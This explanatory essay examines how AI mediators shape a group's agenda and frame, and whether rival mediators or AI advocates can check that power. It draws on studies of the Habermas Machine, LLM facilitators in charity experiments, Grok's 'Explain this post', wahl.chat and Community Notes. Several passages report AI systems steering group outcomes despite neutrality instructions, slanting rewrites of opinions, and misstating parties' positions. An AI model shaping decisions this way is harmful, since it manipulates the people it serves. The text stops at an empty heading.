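# Competing AI Advocates and Rival AI Mediators as a Check on Framing Power

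## What can a single AI mediator do to a group's agenda and frame?

An AI mediator is an AI system that takes in a group's views and produces summaries, options or statements for the whole group. Organizers of civic and workplace discussions increasingly use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for this job because a human mediator costs more and cannot process a thousand submissions. The job gives the mediator influence over the group's agenda and frame. The *agenda* is the list of issues and options a group considers, and their order. A *frame* is the consideration that a description puts first. For example, a town council can treat a rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety, and a councillor who values both may vote differently depending on the frame. *Framing power* is the ability to change a group's decision by choosing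 its agenda and frame, without changing anyone's basic values.

One proposed check on that power is to use several competing AI systems instead of one. Whether this is worth the drawbacks depends partly on how much a single mediator can do, and how it does it.

In the 1980s, the American political scientist William Riker named the strategic use of this power *heresthetics*, the art of winning by restructuring a choice. He distinguished it from rhetoric, which wins by persuading. A politician who is losing on one question can instead raise another issue that divides the majority. Riker's *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986) collects historical cases of the maneuver.

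### Nine residents and a plot of land

Suppose nine residents must decide whether a disused plot becomes housing or a park. They discuss rents and where children can play, and they favor housing 5 to 4. An AI mediator then adds heritage as an issue in its summary of the discussion. The housing plan would demolish an old pump house on the plot, and the park would keep it. Two of the five housing supporters care most about heritage, so they switch, and the park wins 6 to 3.

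This can happen without anyone changing their mind, as some invented numbers show. Each resident has a fixed weight for homes, green space and heritage. They score housing by their weight for homes, and the park by their weight for green space, plus their weight for heritage once heritage is on the list.

| Residents | Homes | Green space | Heritage | Choice before the summary | Choice after it |
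|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three housing supporters | 5 | 1 | 1 | Housing, 5 to 1 | Housing, 5 to 2 |
| Two housing supporters | 3 | 1 | 4 | Housing, 3 to 1 | Park, 5 to 3 |
| Four park supporters | 1 | 4 | 1 | Park, 4 to 1 | Park, 5 to 1 |

The weights are the same before and after. Only the set of considerations that the residents had in view when they voted is different.

Calling this manipulation would be too quick, because the pump house is real and the two residents may be grateful that somebody brought it up. A summary that left it out would have led the group to give the plot to housing, so omitting heritage would have used framing power just as much as including it did. There is no neutral summary against which to measure this one's bias. We can still ask who chose what to include and whether anyone else had the means to choose differently.

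A mediator can also influence the result by choosing which options go on the ballot. Suppose the ballot lists a tower block, a row of terraced houses and a park, and the option with the most first choices wins. If five residents prefer either kind of housing to the park but split three to two between them, the park wins with four votes. A better voting rule would fix this, but no voting rule would fix the heritage case, because there the rankings that people submit have changed.

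Both maneuvers work only when the vote is close. If the residents had favored housing 8 to 1, losing two votes would not have changed the result. The maneuvers also require someone who knows which issue divides the majority. Politicians like those Riker studied had to guess, but a mediator that has just read everyone's private opinion already has that information.

### Inside the Habermas Machine

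The best documented AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. The system writes a group statement, which is meant to express what the members can jointly endorse. The members never address one another. Each communicates privately with the system, which professional mediators call caucus mediation, and learns about the others' views through what the system writes.

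Discretion over the agenda begins with the choice of question, before anybody has written a word. The researchers generated questions by prompting an LLM with samples, vetted the results for the risk of offensive commentary, and kept about 5,500, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It would matter a good deal to the nine residents whether the question was "Should the town build homes on the plot?" or "What should happen to the pump house?"

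Participants then have five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A first model, an LLM that the researchers fine-tuned for the task, reads the opinions and drafts a batch of candidate statements. This step gives the system discretion over both agenda and frame, because each draft settles which considerations appear, which comes first and which get a subordinate clause. Ideally the batch would cover the group's range of views. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' later account of their own system, acknowledges that the original version had no mechanism to make the drafts diverse or representative and only ruled out exact repeats. If every draft about the plot opens with the shortage of homes, no later stage of that round can put the pump house first.

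A second model, the personalized reward model, uses each member's written opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts. These predictions determine which frames reach the group, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that they may be less accurate for people who struggle to put their views into words or who do not write standard English. If a resident mentioned the pump house only in half a clumsy sentence, the model might predict their ranking as if they did not care about it.

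The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method. For each pair of drafts, the rule counts how many members prefer one to the other, and a draft that beats every rival wins. When the majorities run in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rule compares the strength of the chains of majorities that link the drafts. The researchers chose this method for its independence of clones, which means that near-identical candidates do not split the vote. This prevents the trick with the tower block and the terraced houses.

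The system shows members only 4 of its 64 drafts and discards the rest based on predictions of the members' preferences, according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026). The first model writes 16 drafts, the predicted vote keeps one, and the system repeats the process until it has four finalists. The real members then rank those four, and the Schulze method picks the winner.

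Chooi and colleagues also object to the Schulze method itself because it lets a bare majority override everyone else, which is odd in a search for common ground. They imagine a model that produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, independence of clones means that a slight majority preference for the insult is enough for it to win. Their alternative is the *proportional veto core*, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. Under it, a coalition can block a statement if its members all prefer more than a certain share of the other possible statements, and that share is one minus the coalition's share of the group. The four park supporters are four ninths of the residents, so they could block any statement to which they all prefer more than five ninths of the alternatives.

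This protects minorities, but it moves some of the framing power to the less visible choice of how often the drafting model produces each kind of statement. The "share of possible statements" depends on that distribution, which Chooi and colleagues say somebody must choose with care. In their simulations, LLMs that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well by the veto standard, but did significantly worse when the model was badly tuned to the population.

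In the last stage, the members write critiques of the winning statement. The first model uses these critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to produce revised drafts, which go through the same prediction and vote. Each member then chooses between the original winner and the revised one. In three cohorts, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found that people preferred the revision 64 to 68 percent of the time. The critique stage is the members' best chance to restore what the drafts left out, but the system still determines how much of each critique enters the new text and where it goes. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly by the size of each camp, while the revised ones gave the minority more than its proportional weight.

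All these choices serve one target, the highest possible endorsement, and critics argue that the target itself also imposes a frame. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, cites Palomo Hernández's argument that optimization targets, training data and aggregation methods each encode a view of what deliberation is for. Optimizing for text everyone will sign favors leaving out whatever divides the group, which is sometimes the issue it most needs to discuss. Tessler, Evans and colleagues share some of this worry, writing that in very large groups the pursuit of endorsement might yield short, bland statements of little substance.

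The 2024 experiments produced no evidence that the Habermas Machine abused its discretion. Participants preferred its statements to those of trained, paid human mediators 56 percent of the time. Outside raters judged the machine's texts less likely than the human ones to reflect the writer's personal opinion. The researchers also found no link between bias in the statements and changes in participants' beliefs. These results are evidence against crude slant, but they are weaker evidence against omission, because a test of the statements people read cannot detect a consideration missing from every draft.

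### Steering in the charity experiments

An AI mediator might have discretion that makes no difference to what groups decide. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, using $7,200 of real donations. Over three rounds, groups of three strangers divided a budget among charities, with a different three of nine charities in each round. Each member privately set percentages, chatted with the group by text for five minutes, and then set the percentages again. Groups that agreed more closely had more weight in the final payout, so everyone had a reason to converge.

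The first study, with 204 people, compared three fast commercial models from 2025 as facilitators (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), all given the same short prompt. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Every group had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarized the discussion, and one with a facilitator that stepped in when it detected particular failures, such as hasty agreement or a silent member. Both facilitators had instructions to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own. Some people took part twice, so the combined total of 879 participants represents 846 individuals.

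The facilitators had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome, agreement within groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarizing one and 26.4 with the one that watched for failures. There was little room for improvement, since the median group without a facilitator finished at 100.

What the groups agreed on did change. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the round's budget under the facilitator that watched for failures than in unfacilitated rounds, and 3.8 points less under the summarizing facilitator. An equal split would give each charity a third, so the larger drop is about a sixth of an equal share. In the first study, Gemini appeared to raise an animal welfare charity's share, but that study had no unfacilitated rounds, so the baseline for this comparison comes from the other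 study.

Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts and suggest that the facilitator, though instructed not to propose anything, influenced how the group divided the money by repeating what others had proposed. Suppose someone floats an unusual split, such as half to one charity and nothing to another. In an unassisted chat, the remark might scroll away. The facilitator restates it clearly, with the figures, and everyone else then negotiates from that split. In the terms of the housing example, the facilitator promotes an item that a member put on the agenda.

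The explanation is plausible but does not fit the results perfectly. The researchers say the summarizing facilitator in particular restated proposals, yet the shift for the Global Fund for Women was larger under the other one. The steering analysis was also exploratory. The team designed the studies to measure agreement, and did not specify the charity-by-charity comparisons in advance or choose the sample size for them. Nine charities and two facilitators gave eighteen chances for a shift to appear. The main result, with a reported significance level below 0.001, would remain significant after a correction for eighteen comparisons, so chance alone is a poor explanation for it. However, nobody predicted its direction, and a repeat of the experiment might find a different charity losing out.

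Parisi and colleagues also make the more worrying claim that participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators steered. The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for steering, because their questionnaires contain no item on trust. In the second study, average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions, and the sense of having been heard was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either one. When participants compared the rounds directly at the end, however, they tended to prefer a facilitated one. Many explained that the facilitator made sure everyone was heard, although the balance of who spoke had hardly changed. "Preference" is therefore a safer word than "trust". Even so, an organizer who checked only agreement scores and user satisfaction would have concluded that the facilitators were popular and harmless.

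### A slant from one line of a prompt

The shift in the charity experiments was unintended, and its cause is not fully known. An audit of a feature on the social network X did find a cause there. When a user presses "Explain this post", Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, gives three one-sentence points of context. X has published the prompt behind the feature, including four guidelines for a good answer. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave Grok that prompt with 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, five times each. Another AI model then sorted the resulting 1,170 claims by stance.

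For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported the post, 10 percent opposed it, and the rest were neutral. For pro-life posts, more than half of its claims supported the post and 4 percent opposed it. In the researchers' statistical model, the gap in support was 24 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 9 to 38.

They then reran the test, leaving out a different guideline each time. Removing any of three guidelines had little effect on the gap. The fourth instructs Grok to offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". It widened the gap in support by 20 points, and without it the slant was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This guideline applies to posts on any subject and was probably written without abortion in mind, yet it determined which considerations readers would see first when they asked what a post about abortion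 meant.

The audit used xAI's API rather than observing the live site, covered a single topic, and relied on an AI model to label the claims. These limits do not undermine the comparison between guidelines, because the posts and the labeling method were the same for each.

Models can slant text even without such an instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked nine models to improve or draft posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the expressed opinion, for instance toward gun control and against atheism. A mediator performs a similar task when it turns members' opinions into a draft.

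Small shifts of this kind can accumulate if people keep reading and answering one another through the same system. Tsirtsis and colleagues work this out in a model where opinions run from 0 to 1. The AI system turns an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, which pulls it toward a point *ν* that the system treats as neutral; the smaller *m* is, the harder the pull. At each step, people combine their original opinion, with weight *λ*, and the altered opinions of their neighbors, with weight 1 − *λ*. If everybody is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the average opinion finally shifts by the one-time bias of the AI multiplied by

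(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)).

With *m* = 0.9 and fairly pliable people (*λ* = 0.3), the factor is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so an AI system that shifts the average opinion by 0.05 in a single pass eventually shifts it by about 0.095. With stubborn people (*λ* = 0.6), the factor falls to about 0.6, so the long-run shift is smaller than the single-pass shift. In simulations on a real network of Twitter users, with shifts estimated from one model's rewrites, the long-run effect reached 8.9 times the one-time bias. Bias has little time to build up in a two-round process like that of the Habermas Machine, but it has plenty on a platform where people talk through the same AI system every day.

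### Evidence that covert argument does little

In the network model, people absorb a fixed part of whatever they read, but the best field evidence on covert AI influence suggests that they absorb very little. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

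Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot cannot force on its users in ordinary life.

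This is strong evidence against the fear that repeated slanted wording from AI mediators will gradually change what people believe. It should also lower confidence that the compounding in the network model happens at anything like the simulated scale. But it only partly applies to framing power. The covert chatbot had to wait for the user to bring up the policy, whereas a mediator's summary is about the decision itself, and every member has to read it before voting. The experiment also measured attitudes toward one policy, and heresthetics does not require attitudes to change, since the two residents who switched to the park had cared about old buildings all along.

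How much an effect matters also depends on the decision the group is making. A shift of one percentage point is negligible in a survey but can settle a referendum. In the charity experiments, the decision was a set of percentages, so a shift of a few points directly changed the payout. If a group votes 8 to 1, neither covert argument nor a clever summary is likely to matter much. It is reasonable to worry about close decisions where several considerations matter and one system writes the only account that everybody reads.

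### Advocates and rival mediators

Two arrangements are both called competition. An *AI advocate* is an AI system assigned to argue for one faction, viewpoint or person. *Rival mediators* are two or more AI mediators that each serve the whole group, and whose outputs appear side by side or compete for selection. Some designs combine elements of both. In the system that *Habermolt* (2026) describes, each person has an AI agent that represents their opinion, any agent may add a candidate group statement when an important position seems to be missing, and all the agents then rank the candidate statements.

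For the nine residents, an advocate for housing would answer the paragraph about the pump house. It might propose converting the building into flats, which could win back the two residents who had switched. The residents would know it had no duty to be fair to the park and could discount what it wrote. The weakness is that someone must choose which factions get an advocate. If the organizers appoint one for housing and one for the park, they have already decided what the dispute is about. The two residents who care most about heritage then have no advocate, and the pump house comes up only if it helps one of the other sides.

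A rival mediator would write a second summary of the same nine opinions, with the same duty to all nine residents. If the first summary opens with the pump house and the second with the waiting list for homes, anyone who reads both can see that the opening was a choice. Nobody has to list the factions first. But residents can notice such choices only where the summaries differ. If both mediators leave out the pump house, residents won't learn of the omission from the second summary.

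## How can advocates or rival mediators be arranged, and where do they already run?

The nine residents could set up competing AI systems in at least four ways. They could give each faction an AI advocate, or give each person an AI agent of their own. They could ask two mediators to write for everybody, or keep one mediator and assign a second AI system to challenge it. In their simplest forms, the designs look like this:

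| Design | Who speaks | Who sees what | Who selects | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advocate for each faction | One openly partial AI system per faction | Each advocate reads its own side's opinions; residents read every advocate | The residents, by vote | Each faction, or the town for all of them |
| A representative for each person | Nine agents | Each agent reads its own resident's private views and whatever the other agents publish | The agents, by ranking or voting | Each resident, or the platform |
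| Rival mediators | Two or more AI mediators | Every mediator reads all nine opinions; residents compare the drafts | The residents, by vote or by rating | The town, or whoever enters a mediator |
| One mediator with an assigned challenger | The mediator, then the challenger | Both read all nine opinions; residents read the draft and the objections | The residents, after a revision | The town, for both |

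Who can read the private opinions matters as much as who speaks. An advocate that has read everyone's opinion is as able as a mediator to find the issue that splits the majority, and the advocate is trying to win for one side.

### An advocate for each faction

Suppose the town appoints one advocate for housing and one for the park, and the housing advocate begins by talking about rents. If the park advocate has read all nine opinions, it can see that two housing supporters care about old buildings. It brings up the pump house, and the park wins 6 to 3. If it has read only the opinions of the four park supporters, it has to guess what might persuade the others, as the politicians in Riker's cases did.

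The result changes when the park advocate goes first. The housing advocate can then respond to the pump house argument with a new plan to convert the building into flats, which provides half as much housing. The residents' weights stay the same. For the three firm housing supporters, the flats score 3.5 (half of 5 for homes, plus 1 for heritage), against 2 for the park. For the two who care about heritage, the flats score 5.5 (half of 3 for homes, plus 4 for heritage), against 5 for the park. The flats win 5 to 4. In both versions, the advocates did their job and the last speaker won. A second round of replies would help, but somebody has to set the number of rounds.

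The flats are a point in favor of advocates, because an advocate on the losing side has a reason to come up with a plan that none of the nine people proposed. A mediator summarizing their opinions has no particular reason to do so. But advocates have no reason to raise facts that favor neither side. If the soil under the plot is contaminated and cleaning it costs the same under every plan, neither side gains by mentioning it.

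The way advocates are funded also introduces bias. If each faction pays for its own advocate, the richer side can buy the better model. If the town pays for all of them, it chooses the supplier and how many factions to fund.

Some political theorists would defend this design for reasons that have little to do with information. They see democracy as a contest between organized groups such as parties, unions, churches and residents' associations. People work out what they want largely inside these groups, and the groups bargain with one another repeatedly. Adam Przeworski's *Democracy and the Market* (1991) argues that losers accept a defeat because they expect a reasonable chance of winning later. On this view, a mediator that looks for a text everyone can sign is a mistake, because better wording doesn't resolve a conflict of interests and no organized group has promised to keep the resulting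 agreement. These theorists would find it more useful to have an openly partial AI system that helped a tenants' association work out its demands and bargain over them.

David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes a contest of this kind over the algorithm that allocates donor kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the argument at first, but later had to include patients and donor families. The groups argued for about ten years before reaching a compromise that most of them could accept, and nine private chats with a mediator would be a poor substitute for that process.

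The argument works best for advocates that answer to an organization. A tenants' association can brief its advocate, complain about it and replace it. The four park supporters have no association and are grouped only because they gave the same answer to one question. If the town gives "the park side" an AI advocate, nobody in particular is entitled to correct it, and whoever writes its instructions decides what it says the supporters believe.

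### Every German party through one company's models

Germany has tried something close to an advocate for every party, although the parties did not control the advocates. In January 2025, five students launched wahl.chat, a chatbot that answers voters' questions from the parties' election programs. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to heise online's guide to voting tools, *Bundestag election*. The Technical University of Munich's profile, *wahl.chat*, reported that donations paid for the project and that more than 150,000 people had used it shortly before the February election. The chatbot could also assess whether a party's promises were realistic, so the same system presented the party's case and commented on it.

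An AI advocate needs *role fidelity*, meaning it must keep arguing for the side it was assigned. The best test of wahl.chat's role fidelity used the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting guide from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. For the 2025 election, the parties themselves marked 38 statements as "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". In *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) asked wahl.chat where five parties stood on each statement, wording each question two ways, for a total of 380 questions.

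A quarter of wahl.chat's answers differed from the party's own, ranging from 21 percent for the right-wing AfD to 32 percent for the Greens. In 5.5 percent of cases, the chatbot gave the opposite of the party's position. For example, the free-market FDP agrees that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but the chatbot answered that the FDP could be opposed, citing the party's emphasis on innovative, climate-friendly technology. It had filled a gap with a position such a party might plausibly hold.

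Answers also varied from day to day. The Greens agree that Germany should push to abolish the higher EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars. TU Dortmund's *TU Team Investigates Error Susceptibility of AI Voting Aids* (2025) reports that wahl.chat described the party as opposed to the idea on one occasion and neutral on another. A second tool, wahlweise.info, which used Meta's Llama model, deviated from the parties' positions in 54 percent of the checks.

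The one-in-four mismatch rate probably overstates how badly wahl.chat misread the party programs, because most mismatches involved a neutral answer from either the party or the chatbot. The parties had also answered the Wahl-O-Mat directly, while the chatbot worked largely from programs that may not address a given statement. The reversed positions, one in every eighteen answers, are harder to excuse, because a party would not accept that error rate from a spokesperson.

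The test covered the early February 2025 version of wahl.chat, and OpenAI has since replaced those models several times. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but they can still favor some parties over others. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommended a party to 6,022 German survey respondents based on their policy preferences and priorities. Most of them would have ended up with a party closer to their views if they had followed the advice. But Gemini recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard model that measures the distance between voters and parties, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

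The tilt was in the opposite direction when Dormuth and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its own view of the Wahl-O-Mat statements. Its answers matched Die Linke's by 81 percent and the AfD's by 27 percent. Giving advice and stating opinions are different tasks, so the two results do not show a trend. But they suggest that a party whose advocate runs on someone else's model cannot assume it knows which way the model leans.

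### A representative for each person

If every resident has an agent, nobody has to divide residents into factions. In *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, Grandi (2018) proposed "voting avatars" that would debate and vote on behalf of each citizen, to remedy low participation in direct democracy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) develops a similar proposal that César Hidalgo made in 2018. Its first condition is that an agent must represent a citizen's preferences well enough before it can extend that citizen's participation.

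The boldest proposal, *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025), would give every citizen an AI delegate built to reflect their political views, moral intuitions and spending priorities. The delegates would read and vote on every bill, and citizens could step in at any time. Lavi worries that propagandists could manipulate the public or the bots, and that digital voting endangers the secret ballot. The objection she finds most pressing is that someone has to build the system centrally and then give up the power of running it, which people who acquire power rarely do. Her only reply is to bet on developing the idea anyway, since an idea nobody develops will certainly never be used.

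Lavi's model gives everybody a vote on everything, but the bills are still written by whoever drafts them now. Those drafters keep the power to frame each choice before the bots vote on it. For example, the nine bots would approve "build homes on the plot" 5 to 4 but reject "demolish the pump house and build homes" 6 to 3.

Habermolt goes further, because its agents can write candidate statements as well as rank them. The agents of the two residents who care about heritage could put the pump house forward even if nobody else had mentioned it, though this depends on what they know about their residents. Each Habermolt agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a written memory. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions, joins those where it judges its memory sufficient, writes an opinion and ranks the statements. It does this without contacting the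 user. By May 2026, the platform had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

Letting agents work unattended allows the system to grow, but representation weakens when they do. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, against 0.649 after interviews (1 means identical), though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unattended opinions opened with the same phrase.

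Users can correct all of this, and Habermolt emails them each week about something their agent did that may have misrepresented them. *Habermolt* reports that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Most of the other 83 probably never looked, since nothing important depended on the outcome, though they may have been satisfied. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys, two of the platform's builders, warn that an agent nobody corrects ends up reflecting the company that made its model. If nine such agents ran on the same model, the result would be close to giving a single mediator nine votes.

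### Rival mediators, and the notes on X

In the third design, two mediators would each read the nine opinions and write a proposal for everyone. The method of choosing between the proposals determines whom the mediators have reason to write for. Under a simple majority vote, a proposal that pleases the five housing supporters wins even if the other four dislike it. *Bridging selection* instead picks proposals rated well by people who usually disagree with each other.

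X uses bridging selection in Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and a public algorithm decides which notes everyone sees. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out the core of the rule. The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

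*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is how generous raters are in general, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is. The product *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ measures how well the note's slant matches the rater's viewpoint, which the algorithm learns from past ratings. The note's own score, *i*ₙ, captures the approval that these terms don't explain. X shows the note if that score is high enough.

Suppose that eight of the nine residents favored housing. Set *μ* and *i*ᵤ to zero, and give the eight a viewpoint of 1 and the lone park supporter a viewpoint of −1. A statement calling for homes on the whole plot gets a 1 from each of the eight and a 0 from the park supporter. Its average rating is 0.89, but the algorithm attributes half of the eight's approval to their viewpoint, which leaves a score of 0.5. A second statement calls for homes and a playground. Four of the eight rate it 1, and everyone else,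 including the park supporter, rates it 0.5. This statement wins because its score is about 0.63, even though its average is only 0.72.

This works on X because the algorithm can use a long record of who disagrees with whom. Nine neighbors who have never rated anything have no such record. The town would have to group them some other way, such as by their first vote on the plot, so it would still be deciding who belongs to which faction.

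Li and colleagues proposed that AI systems compete with people to write notes, while only people rate them. X adopted this arrangement for Community Notes in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A new AI writer must pass automated checks on its 50 latest notes, covering broken links, abuse, and whether the notes address a post's claims without adding opinion. After that, its daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus those rated unhelpful, divided by all its notes that count. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows the maximum of 500. The writers' control over the agenda is limited because the posts come from users' requests for notes and similar signals, such as users asking Grok whether a post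 is true.

In June 2026, a single AI writer, the Community Writer, produced 41 percent of all proposed notes on X and 52 percent of the notes that reached "helpful" status. SpaceXAI runs both X and the Community Writer. The Community Writer must follow the same admission rules and quotas as its competitors, and its code is public, but SpaceXAI wrote the rules and has no strong rival. Of the 65 AI accounts that began the admission process, 32 published notes and 19 were still active, and the Community Writer itself uses several accounts.

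Many AI notes also face no competition from people. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need for another, but people may have been busy elsewhere. Where rival notes do exist, raters can compare them, but ordinary readers see only those that pass, so most of the public does not see two frames side by side on Community Notes.

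In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) deployed their own AI note writer and compared its notes with human ones. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. About 18.0 percent of the human notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 13.1 percent of the AI notes.

That comparison is unfair to the AI writer because people could write a note immediately, while X released a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. On posts that received both kinds, 66 percent of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes collect more ratings (the median was 51 for human notes and 22 for AI notes), and the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes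 did slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.18. With those scores, the difference in how many notes reached "helpful" status was too small to distinguish from chance.

Individual ratings favored the AI notes more clearly, but unevenly. When the researchers sorted raters into three political camps, the AI notes had an advantage of about 10 points out of 100 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 1 point among right-leaning raters. That gap is a concern for a system meant to find text acceptable to both sides. The study also excluded all other AI writers, so it compares AI with people but doesn't show how AI writers affect one another.

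Li and colleagues had foreseen that AI writers might all settle on one "optimally inoffensive" style. The incentive is there, since the Community Writer filters its drafts through models that predict the raters' verdict and deletes notes that do badly in their first few ratings. That may do little harm in a fact check, but a mediator tuned the same way might leave the pump house out of a proposal for the plot because one camp does not want to hear about it.

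### One mediator with an assigned challenger

The cheapest arrangement is probably to add a challenger to an existing mediator. The mediator drafts a summary that opens with the shortage of homes. The challenger reads the same nine opinions, finds the half sentence about the pump house, and objects that the draft omits it. The challenger needs the opinions to do this, because with only the draft it could criticize the reasoning but could not detect what was left out. Because the town buys and instructs both systems, it can also weaken the challenger by telling it to be brief.

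Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested a related arrangement, with the AI system challenging the group's majority instead of a mediator's summary. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chatted online for 20 minutes to choose a team leader or a contractor. The instructions nudged seniors toward a safe option and juniors toward a bold one, and the juniors believed the seniors' evaluation would affect their pay.

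Every group had one round without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages, usually phrased as a question. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it private objections, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell the junior's objections from GPT-4o's.

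| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety (feeling free to disagree) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

The private channel was meant to protect the juniors, but they felt less safe and more marginalized when they had it. They also wrote more, although that difference was not significant after a statistical correction. The interviews suggest that juniors felt worse because they could see their own arguments dismissed without being able to say whose they were. Some seniors admitted that they had ignored what the AI system wrote because it was not a person. The plain counterarguments did not have this problem. They made disagreement seem normal, and one junior said they felt less alone in holding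 a different view.

Neither system did much to improve the juniors' chances of winning. About 80 percent of the final decisions followed the seniors' preference, and Lee and colleagues say that the counterarguments left the outcomes largely unchanged. The exact figures are not very reliable, because each AI condition had only 12 juniors, all playing an assigned role. Even so, the juniors who heard the counterarguments were happier and still mostly lost, so a dissenter's satisfaction does not prove that the challenger has checked anybody's power.

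### What the organizer still decides

In all four designs, the organizer still controls the opening question. Low and Duys illustrate the problem with a Habermolt deliberation on banning social media for children under 15. An agent that asks a parent how worried they are about children's mental health online will push them toward a ban. If it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online, the same parent will lean against one. Both questions are fair. The agent asks them in a private interview before any competition begins, so a rival that sees only the resulting opinion cannot object to the question that produced it.

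The organizer also controls who can enter. X sets the tests that AI writers must pass, and a town would have to decide which companies may supply a mediator. But when entry is open, one person could send several agents into a Habermolt deliberation to pull the result their way, as Low and Duys note.

The selection rule can matter as much as anything the competitors write. *Habermolt* compared ten ways of producing a group statement from the same opinions, with AI models scoring the results on ten deliberations. Ranking by the agents produced the statement they were most likely to recognize as their own, but it was vague. A single model told to be specific wrote a statement that a policymaker could use but fewer agents recognized, so whoever picks the method is choosing between recognition and usefulness.

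The same thing happens if the nine residents choose among three plans: the original housing, the park, and the flats in the pump house. If the town picks the plan with the most first choices, the housing vote splits three to two, as it did between the tower block and the terraced houses, and the park wins. If the town compares the plans in pairs, as the Schulze method does, the flats beat the park 5 to 4 and the original housing 6 to 3. Under bridging selection, the flats would score poorly because none of the four park supporters likes them, and possibly no plan would pass. The residents' preferences are the same under all three rules, and the organizer chose the rule before anybody ranked the plans.

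## When do competing frames cancel each other out?

Suppose the town shows the nine residents two summaries side by side, one opening with the shortage of homes and the other with the lack of green space. People who favor rival mediators hope the two openings will cancel each other out, so that the residents vote as they would have without seeing either one. Political scientists have tested this idea for about twenty years, mostly with news articles and survey questions. In these experiments, opposing frames often cancel out, provided readers find both arguments convincing and see them at about the same time.

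### Two kinds of framing effect

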